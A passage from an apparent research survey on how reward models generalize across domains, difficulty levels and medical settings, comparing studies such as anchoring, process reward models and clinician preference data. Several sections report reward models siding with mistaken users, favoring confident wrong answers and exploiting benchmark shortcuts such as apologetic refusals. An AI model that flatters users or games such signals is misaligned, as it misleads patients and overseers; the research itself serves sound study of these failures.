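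For most of the shifts the team examined, replacing 6 of the 650 source pairs with target pairs completely changed how the model generalized. On the length shift, however, the model kept favoring short answers even when 10 percent of its training pairs contradicted that rule.

### Better on the source, worse on the target

The labels in GENIES were mostly clear-cut. In high-stakes domains, a developer may also use a weaker model to produce labels, which adds a second source of error. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, separated the two sources of error. They trained a small "teacher" reward model on half of a dataset with its original labels, then had it label the other half. A larger "student" learned only from the teacher's labels, which were probabilities. If the teacher gave answer A a 70 percent chance of being better, the student learned to predict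 70 percent.

The experiments used Llama and Qwen models, with small teachers (1 billion parameters for Llama, 1.7 billion for Qwen) and 8-billion-parameter students. Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student was trained on only one dataset, then tested on all three in its category.

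The study uses three measures:

source gain = student's source accuracy − teacher's source accuracy

target gain = student's target accuracy − teacher's target accuracy

net transfer = target gain − any loss on the source

All of the following cases use HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target. In SEAM, an earlier method, the large model writes reasons and the small model picks the final label. Anchoring is the study's new method.

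| Student and method | Source accuracy, teacher → student | Target accuracy, teacher → student | Source gain | Target gain | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 74.03 → 75.74 | 52.96 → 54.42 | +1.71 | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| Qwen, anchoring | 75.74 → 76.07 | 59.43 → 56.82 | +0.33 | −2.61 | −2.61 |
| Llama, SEAM | 74.03 → 58.36 | 52.96 → 62.91 | −15.67 | +9.95 | −5.72 |

A developer who tested the Qwen student only on HelpSteer3 would see a small improvement and miss the larger loss on Anthropic Helpful. The SEAM student gained almost 10 points on the target but lost more than 15 on the source, which shows why the net measure subtracts source losses. The Llama student in the first row beat its teacher on both the source and the target, but its 54 percent on the target is barely better than guessing.

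The study also reports an older measure, which divides the student's gain over the teacher by the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on the original labels. The result can be absurdly large when that gap is small. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap was 0.08 points, so a gain of 1.23 points counted as 1,537.5 percent.

Most of the students' loss on the target domain came from the choice of source domain, and more accurate source labels would not have removed it. A large model trained on the source's original labels scored 5.22 points lower on the target, on average, than one trained on the target's own labels. Students trained on the teacher's labels with standard training scored only another 1.15 points lower. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains reward models to score steps in the work of groups of agents, reports a similar loss of 5.8 points when it moves them to a related dataset.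 Training on an imperfect source was still better than none, since these reward models scored 7.6 points higher than a baseline that ranks steps by the probability the agent's own model assigns to them.

A shared topic doesn't guarantee good transfer. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful both contain human judgments of helpfulness, but the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 60.98 percent on Anthropic Helpful, while the one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.64 percent. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board, and it did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on the whole site. It scored 83.3 percent on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, compared with 84.4 percent for the model trained on the whole site and 77.0 percent for one trained on Reddit. Reddit covers far more everyday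 conversation, so the quality of the votes may have mattered more than their subject.

Le and colleagues can't tell which difference between their datasets causes the transfer loss. Prompts in HelpSteer3 average 565 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56. The labeling methods also differ. Anthropic's annotators chose between two answers, while HelpSteer3 collected graded preferences from several annotators. The loss could come from covariate shift, labeling-rule shift or both.

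### Anchoring the representations

Their remedy starts from the idea that a pretrained model already contains features useful for judging many kinds of answers, and that training on one source may replace them with features specific to that source. Anchoring, which they call ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model:

total loss = preference loss + λ · (D(A) + D(B))

For each token of a response, the model's last layer produces a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text so far. D(A) is the average squared difference between the student's numbers and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, across all tokens of response A, and D(B) is the same for response B. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and the study used 0.0001. If every number moved by 10, D would be 100 for each response and the penalty would be 0.0001 × (100 + 100) = 0.02.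 That is small next to a preference loss of 0.20, so the student can still learn from the labels. The developer discards the frozen copy after training, which took about 14 percent longer in a representative run.

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. For the Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, it raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 0.60 points to 4.41. However, the count of 60 overstates the evidence, because the study counts target gain and net transfer separately even though they are equal whenever the student does at least as well as its teacher on the source.

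On average, students fell 6.37 points short of a large model trained on the target's own labels with standard training, and 5.45 points short with anchoring. Anchoring reduced the part of the gap due to the teacher's imperfect labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it left the 5.22 points due to the domain, so it does little to correct for choosing the wrong source.

Anchoring also failed in some cases. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 stayed below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful at all three penalty strengths tested, and also when the researchers anchored middle layers instead. For the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring produced a gain of 2.08 points on HelpSteer3, compared with 4.59 from standard training. A simpler penalty on changes to the model's parameters did better than anchoring on one target (9.03 points against 7.93) and much worse on another (4.16 against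 8.19).

Anchoring might also preserve features a developer would rather lose. Christian and colleagues examined publicly available reward models trained with a different penalty, meant to preserve the capabilities of the base model's representations. The gap between Llama and Gemma was still striking after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. They suggest that the penalty may partly explain the gap, but they did not test its effect separately.

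### Shortcuts in recent reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have tried to train it out. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this bias, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a sound reward model should prefer both correct answers to the wrong one equally often. The oldest model, from 2023, favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

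Hedging had a larger effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favored the confident one. A bias like this would make a policy overconfident with patients.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether a user's opinion changes the scores. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models sided with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The researchers could reduce the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The same fix failed for agreement because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. In the source data, agreeing with the user and being correct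 may coincide too often for training to separate them.

Standard tests can miss a reward model's shortcuts when the same shortcuts work on the test data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. A reward model that favored apologies would do well on those questions even if it couldn't tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Tests that control for style are harder to pass this way. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models were close to random on the hard, style-controlled part of one such test, RM-Bench.

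### Whether larger models help

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from StackExchange. With more parameters and more data, the models generally seemed to rely less on surface features such as an answer's length or formatting. Models of every size got better at spotting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the point. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, the smallest model did not improve on any as training went on, while the largest improved on all of them.

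Fein and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because two of their models came from the same training pipeline and differed mainly in size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model sided with a mistaken user 43 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models was only slightly lower in the larger model, with an average correlation of 0.09 rather than 0.12. Size was not the only influence, since another 8-billion-parameter model, from a different developer, sided with the mistaken user 58 percent of the time.

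The gains are much less reliable where the target involves a different idea of what is better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on more data did not lastingly improve models of any size on tests of subjective preference. This was partly because the larger models had come to favor long answers less, while the people and AI systems that labeled some of the tests still favored them. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but further training still didn't help.

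Le and colleagues' figures for original labels are also mixed. After training on HelpSteer3, the larger Llama model scored 8 points higher than the smaller one on Anthropic Helpful. The larger Qwen model scored 3.5 points higher than the smaller one on HelpSteer3 itself but about a point lower on Anthropic Helpful. In GENIES, larger models did better on shifts that were only large, but on average no better on shifts designed to expose a wrong rule. Their errors also overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in policies. The rate of unsafe advice outside the training domain rose with the rate inside it, and this linear relationship was roughly the same across model sizes.

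Pretraining may have more influence on larger models. When Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" was generally wider in the larger models. They did not train reward models at those sizes, so it is unknown whether preference labels would remove the wider gap. In their experiments with models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, whereas ClinAlign, the medical relabeling project, had 7,034.

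## Using easy or checkable tasks in place of hard ones

A developer can also train a model on easier problems in the same subject. People label the problems they can check, and the developer hopes the model will also judge well on problems that nobody available can check. For example, a hospital might train a reward model on labels for colds and sprained ankles, then use it on rare metabolic disorders. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people can't reliably tell whether its output is right.

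Another option is to train on a subject where answers are easy to check, usually mathematics, and rely on careful reasoning carrying over to law or medicine. The evidence is somewhat better for training on easier tasks in the same subject, but nearly all the evidence for both approaches comes from questions with an answer key.

### Easy training data and hard tests

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether easy examples can prepare a model for hard questions, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They mainly used Llama 2, a model now several generations old. Their four question sets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and grade-school word problems. They sorted the questions by human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, expert rating and number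 of reasoning steps, and by how hard the questions were for smaller models. They then gave the model either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. Some runs used eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and others trained the model on 160.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that easy data delivers:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

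All the terms are accuracies on hard questions. Suppose the model gets 50 percent right without examples, 58 percent after easy examples and 60 percent after hard ones. Easy data then recovers 8 of the 10 points gained with hard data, or 80 percent. Unlike the elicitation measure in GENIES, this measure subtracts the model's accuracy without any training.

In most of the experiments, easy data recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap. It recovered less when the team trained the model on word problems instead of prompting it. A larger difference in difficulty between the easy and hard questions also reduced the benefit. On college science questions, 8th-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74 percent of the gap, while 3rd-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

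Assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, Hase and colleagues found that spending a fixed budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. Training on easy data also gave better results on the high-school and college questions when 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong.

Hase and colleagues think that the ten examples of school science bring out knowledge of college physics that the model already has from pretraining, since the examples themselves can't teach it. If so, the method would be promising for anything that textbooks cover well. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

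### Training the judge on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to the model that judges solutions. Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so they expected a judge to do better than a solution-writing model on harder problems. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They gave the models human supervision for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

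The team trained a reward model on the easy problems and had another model write many solutions to each test problem. For each problem, they then chose the final answer whose solutions had the highest total reward score. This beat a simple majority vote by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

Using the same kind of reward model to train a policy worked less well on hard problems. The best 7-billion-parameter policy solved 34.0 percent of 500 test problems, compared with 33.0 percent for an earlier model trained on all levels. But most of its improvement came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, about three more problems out of roughly 260. A different training algorithm, also given the hard questions, lowered accuracy on them to 10.7 percent.

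The results for programming again favor using the reward model to choose among finished answers. Sun and colleagues trained one on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of interview-level problems solved outright rose from 3.3 percent with a single attempt to 10.7 percent. On competition problems, of which there were only 100, it rose from 0 to 3 percent.

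### Ranking difficulty by what models get wrong

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different definition of difficulty. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the students were language models. A public leaderboard supplied the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models to each of six question sets. The version of the theory they used, the Rasch model, is:

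P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

θ_j is the ability of the model and β_i is the difficulty of the question. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a model competing against a question instead of one response against another. A model with ability 1 has a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12 percent chance on a question of difficulty 3. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once gives a high difficulty to questions that only strong models get right.

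Kordi and colleagues sorted each question set by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. They then trained each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and compared its accuracy on the other nine bins before and after training.

The gains were mostly in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 14 subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. When the gap between training and test difficulty was large enough, training made models worse, whether they had trained on easier or harder questions. On varied reasoning tasks, for example, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions. Performance on school science questions hardly changed, whichever bin the models trained on. On grade-school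 word problems, transfer was moderate for Qwen models and small for Llama models.

The difficulty scores were largely unrelated to human ideas of difficulty. Longer answers were associated with harder questions in MATH (a correlation of 0.56) but with easier ones in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated transfer because sets of questions that people find hard include many that are easy for models.

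That criticism is fair, but the studies also measure different things. Hase and colleagues asked whether training on easy data works nearly as well as training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on one bin beats no training at all. Both findings can be true if hard data doesn't help much either. The studies also started with different kinds of models. Kordi and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, and training such a model on a narrow set of questions can damage it. Their smallest question set had only about 76 questions per bin, and the models trained on them five times.

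Human difficulty still matters to a developer who is short of labels, because it determines which cases people can label. Model difficulty helps predict whether the training will transfer. In all of these studies, transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, so success on slightly harder cases is poor evidence about much harder ones. Kordi and colleagues trained only models that answer questions, so they didn't test the claim that judges transfer better.

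### Reward models that score each step

Mathematics is the usual substitute subject because each step of a solution can be checked as right or wrong. A process reward model uses this by giving each step a score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the step is correct. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution.

To compare solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one score, often by taking the lowest. A solution with steps scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90 gets 0.20, since one bad step can ruin an argument. A weighted vote then adds the scores of solutions that give the same answer. If three solutions answer "A" with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer "B" with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, "B" wins by 1.7 to 0.7, although more solutions gave "A".

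In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models trained on mathematics help in other subjects. They took up to 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro and had a Llama model write 16 solutions to each. They also trained their own process reward model, VersaPRM, on other questions from all 14 subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to a simple majority vote.

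| Subject | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained (Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM) | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.14 | +2.14 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +1.47 |

The mathematics-trained model helped in physics, which uses a lot of mathematics, but hardly at all in law or health. VersaPRM did better in every subject, though its gain in health was about three questions out of 140.

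VersaPRM had the advantage of training on the same kind of multiple-choice question as the test. To check whether this explained its lead, Zeng and colleagues trained one model on only the mathematics questions from their data and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The model trained on the mix did better in other subjects and slightly better in mathematics, so the variety of subjects mattered, not just familiarity with the format.

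VersaPRM still depended on answer keys. A larger Llama model labeled the steps of the 84,098 training solutions, using a prompt that included the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. In a small manual check, the researchers agreed with 83 percent of the model's verdicts that a solution was fully correct. Agreement fell to 7 percent when they removed both the answer and the definitions from the prompt. A developer who uses this method on questions without an answer key may therefore get very poor labels.

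### When step scores stop helping

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared reward models that score each step of a solution with ones that score the whole solution, to see whether scoring steps is the right design outside mathematics. They built two versions of each, one that outputs a score directly and one that writes a critique before its verdict. All four used the same base model and training questions.

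In mathematics, models that output a score directly did better when they scored each step than when they scored the whole solution, as earlier studies had found. That advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The most reliable design there was a model that wrote a critique of the whole solution, and the least reliable was one that wrote a critique of each step. The whole-solution critic also did well on medical and legal exams. It was clearly the best on solutions from one of the two models tested there, and about level with the step-by-step critic on solutions from the other.

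Longer solutions are part of the reason. Suppose a process reward model wrongly and independently rejects 3 percent of good steps. It would accept a correct 5-step solution 86 percent of the time, but a correct 30-step solution only 40 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error of a step-based score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a whole-solution score stays within a fixed bound.

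Process reward models also do badly at judging solutions that recover from a mistake. Their training usually assumes that everything after the first mistake is wrong, but a model can correct a mistake in a later step. In the mathematics test set, 15.3 percent of solutions contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer, and process reward models did particularly poorly on these. The process reward model that outputs numbers directly also lost accuracy quickly when the researchers deliberately corrupted step labels in the mathematics data.

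The whole-solution critic is much slower than a model that outputs only a number, taking 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005. The comparison also counts a solution as good if its final answer is right. This can miss flawed reasoning, which matters in medicine because a doctor may follow the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

### From mathematics to medicine and back

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reasoning itself. In one example, several steps of a solution rely on an invented blood test result, but the final diagnosis is still correct, so a score based on the final answer would miss the error.

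Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has 6,500 medical questions, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one into which language models inserted errors of 14 types. The team had 86 physicians review the data. They report error recall, which is the share of wrong steps that a reward model flags, and the share of correct steps it accepts. Both measures are necessary because a model that flags every step has perfect error recall.

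They tested six publicly available reward models, most of them built for mathematics, and reported medical results only for the three whose published mathematics scores they could approximately reproduce. To test transfer from medicine to mathematics, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on another 6,870 medical questions and tested it on ProcessBench and PRMBench, two benchmarks for detecting errors in mathematical reasoning.

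| Judge | Tested on | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Medicine | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | Medicine | 5.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Medicine | 4.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge | Medicine | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Medically trained Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| Medically trained Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench | 53.1% | 95.4% |
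| Medically trained Qwen3-8B | PRMBench | 24.7% | 97.8% |

The best mathematics-trained model missed more than two-thirds of the medical errors, and the other two missed about 95 percent. A stricter threshold for accepting steps would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. GPT-5.4 caught more errors than any of the others without special training, but it rejected about a quarter of the correct steps.

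Zheng and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric, because the medically trained model ranked fourth out of ten process reward models on both mathematics benchmarks, an impressive result without mathematical step labels. But it missed three-quarters of the errors on PRMBench, so its ranking doesn't show that it judges mathematics dependably.

The base model also made a large difference. A Llama model with the same medical training scored slightly higher than the Qwen model in medicine (87.2 against 86.6 on the benchmark's combined score) but less than half as high on ProcessBench (25.2 against 55.3). Some of the apparent transfer from medicine to mathematics may therefore come from Qwen's pretraining. Medical training did improve the Qwen model. With its threshold set to accept about as many correct steps as the trained version, the untrained version caught only 8 percent of the errors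 on PRMBench. Zheng and colleagues caution that part of this gain may come simply from learning to score steps, whatever the subject.

### What an answer key leaves out

A checkable task can be a poor substitute for the real one even when both have the same structure. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, took everyday planning problems, such as finding the shortest time to prepare a salad when some steps can overlap. They rewrote each problem as a graph and as computer code without changing the underlying calculation. Models trained only on graphs or code got good at those but didn't reliably improve on the plain-language problems.

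Training on graphs first did help. A small model trained on graphs and then on plain language solved 78.2 percent of the plain-language test problems, compared with 69.8 percent for one trained for the same number of steps on plain language alone. A model trained in the reverse order solved 43.1 percent. A checkable substitute can therefore help, but in these experiments only when training ended on the real task.

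These planning problems still have one right answer and state every fact needed to find it. Patients often leave out something important, and the best response may then be to ask a question, which few exam questions reward. MedPRMBench comes closer because some of its errors omit a necessary earlier step or a safety check. The medically trained model caught 97.5 percent of altered numbers but only 68.8 percent of missing safety checks and 53.4 percent of missing prerequisites.

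Zheng and colleagues trained one model without any questions that involved a missing safety check. They trained a second model with the same number of similar questions removed, but kept most of the ones involving a missing safety check. The second model's recall for missing safety checks was 20 points higher, but its overall score was only 0.57 higher, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would barely notice the difference.

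Some medical decisions also have no single correct answer. A frail patient may reasonably refuse a treatment that offers a few more months of life with severe side effects, and another patient with the same illness may accept it. Questions with an answer key tend to exclude such cases, and cleaning the data can remove others on which people disagree. For MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions as a result. This probably removed some mistakes by physicians, but it may also have removed cases in which the physician was right.

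Hase and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, since they could test only questions that people had already labeled reliably. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cases where experts disagree on what a good answer is. For those cases, a developer needs comparisons or rubrics that show what clinicians prefer, as well as a record of which answers are correct.

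## General preferences and clinical judgment

Clinicians' judgments are expensive, so developers of medical AI often use substitutes. They may use a judge trained mostly on general data instead of a clinician to compare two answers, a clinician's choice of the better answer instead of a direct safety rating, or a language model instead of a real patient. Success with one substitute is weak evidence that the others will work. A reward model could predict every clinician's choice and still favor an unsafe answer that clinicians preferred, and a policy that handles simulated patients well may miss information that a frightened real patient leaves out.

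### General and medical judges

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing models predict which of two answers a clinician will prefer. All the questions concern medical images, such as scans and tissue slides. The team took them from five public datasets, kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and had medical professionals revise or drop the unclear ones. This left 1,026 questions about 13 organ systems, each with two answers sampled from a pool written by 12 models. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience chose the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality.

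Guessing would match the practitioners about half the time. The open models with up to 13 billion parameters matched them between 51.2 percent (Molmo-7B) and 65.0 percent (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) of the time. Extra size didn't reliably help, since LLaVA-v1.5 scored about 54 percent with both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues describe the performance of even the best proprietary models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, as moderate. Models built for medicine, such as HuatuoGPT-Vision, struggled to beat chance.

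That last result is less surprising because developers had trained the medical models to answer questions, not to compare answers. Baseline models improved substantially when Ding and colleagues trained them on examples of judging, and medical training also produced a much better judge of reasoning steps in MedPRMBench. Practice at judging therefore seems to matter at least as much as medical knowledge. However, all 32 judge models are now old, and general practitioners may not be the right people to settle questions about tissue slides.

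*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that answer questions. It asks nine open-weight models to supply the specialist's contribution to tumor boards, the meetings where specialists discuss how to treat a patient's cancer. Three of the four medical models took the bottom three places, and the fourth, Meditron3-70B, only matched a general model with 14 billion parameters. Two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did best. Critical error rates ranged from 5.6 to 43.5 percent across the nine models. The paper attributes the medical models' results to the specialist questions, which require reasoning about a particular patient that general medical knowledge doesn't supply. Differences between the base models may also explain part of the gap.

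### Preferred answers and safe answers

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether asking clinicians which of two answers is better reveals which one is safe. Their data come from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 paired judgments of answers from 13 models, covering 76 specialties.

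The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The study treats two of these criteria as critical to safety: harmlessness, which means avoiding dangerous recommendations, and accuracy, which includes agreement with current guidelines. A rating of −1 means the answer could mislead or omits a key constraint, and −2 means a severe failure. The study counts both ratings as failures.

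Elhassan and colleagues compare the choices with the ratings in two ways:

safety contradiction rate (SCR) = share of comparisons in which the clinician rated the preferred answer lower than the rejected one

safety non-informativeness rate (SNIR) = share of comparisons in which the clinician rated the preferred answer no higher than the rejected one

If a clinician prefers answer A but rates it +1 for harmlessness and answer B +2, the comparison counts toward both rates. If she rates both +1, the comparison counts only toward the SNIR. The final column below is 100 percent minus the SNIR.

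| Criterion | Comparisons | SCR | SNIR | Preferred answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 4.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 2.1% | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 4.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 2.4% | 41.5% | 58.5% |

These figures support preference labels more than the paper's title suggests. Most of the SNIR consists of ties. Clinicians gave both answers the same harmlessness rating in 42.0 percent of comparisons. When the ratings differed, the preferred answer had the higher one 93 percent of the time for harmlessness and 97 percent for accuracy. This agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. The rates also cover only the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the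 total.

The ties are a problem for training, however. A preference label doesn't distinguish two answers tied at +2 from two tied at −2. In 19.8 percent of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. A reward model trained on those pairs can learn only from whatever else appealed to the clinician.

To find out what explained the clinicians' choices, Elhassan and colleagues predicted them from different sets of features. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness ratings and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which the study calls surface features. Whether an answer refused or urged the patient to seek care added almost nothing (0.0002). The surface features also explained more than the accuracy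 and harmlessness ratings in surgery, internal medicine and pediatrics, and most of all in urology.

The study concludes that presentation slightly outweighs safety in clinicians' choices. But the two sets of features overlap a great deal, since all the features together gave a fit of only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by about 0.14. Classifying completeness as a surface feature is also debatable, because an incomplete answer about chest pain may omit the advice to call an ambulance.

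### Checking the ranking of models

Elhassan and colleagues also estimated a Bradley–Terry score for each model. A higher score means clinicians preferred the model's answers more often. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
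| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

By these scores, a clinician would prefer GPT-OSS to GPT-4o in about 82 percent of comparisons, yet the two models failed on harmlessness at similar rates. Clinicians also preferred Meditron, a medically trained version of Llama, to plain Llama, although Meditron's failure rate was more than twice as high.

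The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failure, but its figure doesn't make clear whether preference is expressed as a score or as a rank. If it is a score, the negative correlation means that preferred models fail less often, which would contradict the paper's argument. If it is a rank, with 1 for the most preferred model, the correlation means that preferred models fail more often.

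Across the 12 models in the study's own results table, preference score is almost unrelated to how often a model's answers fail. Its rank correlation is about −0.06 with harmlessness failures and about −0.08 with accuracy failures. These results support the warning against using a preference leaderboard as a safety leaderboard, but they don't show that clinicians favor dangerous models.

Even the near-zero correlation is hard to interpret, because the models weren't tested on the same cases. Specialties chose models that suited their work, and five of the twelve models also had to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), on which they failed between 35 and 53 percent of the time. Those cases probably explain much of GPT-4o's poor accuracy. Leaving out the five models changes the correlation for harmlessness to about +0.2, which means little with only seven models. Elhassan and colleagues say that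 their table isn't a direct comparison of the models' safety.

One correction reversed the preference label whenever a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for accuracy or harmlessness. Refitting the scores with the reversed labels changed the ranking noticeably. The correction can't handle ties, so a pair of equally harmful answers still produces a winner.

### Where the failures concentrate

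An overall failure rate also hides large differences between specialties. Here the study counts an answer as dangerous if it failed on accuracy, harmlessness or both.

| Specialty | Answers | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, ECG reading | 1,226 | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 38.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 34.6% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% |

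The average rate of dangerous answers a developer sees depends on the mix of questions. If 90 percent of questions are about reproductive health and 10 percent about pathology, the rates above imply that about 7 percent of answers are dangerous. With the proportions reversed, about 35 percent are. A developer who knows the mix in advance can correct for this covariate shift. The zero for general surgery is weak evidence of safety, since a true rate of 5 percent would produce no failures in 41 answers about one time in eight.

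The specialties also received prompts of different lengths, averaging about 16 words in endocrinology and 98 in intensive care, and longer prompts generally led to worse answers. In infectious diseases, the average harmlessness rating was 1.58 for short prompts and −0.19 for long ones, but the overall average was still 1.41 because most prompts were short. Across the whole dataset, harmlessness failures rose from 22 percent on shorter prompts to 37 percent on longer ones, while refusals and advice to seek care remained rare. Both percentages exceed every individual model's overall rate, so the study must have calculated them differently, and the increase is more useful than the percentages themselves.

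### What physicians agree on

HealthBench, the set of health conversations that the ClinAlign project used for training and testing, scores answers against a list of specific criteria instead of comparing two answers. According to the 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to build it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 mostly model-generated conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. A criterion might require the answer to recommend emergency care. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points.

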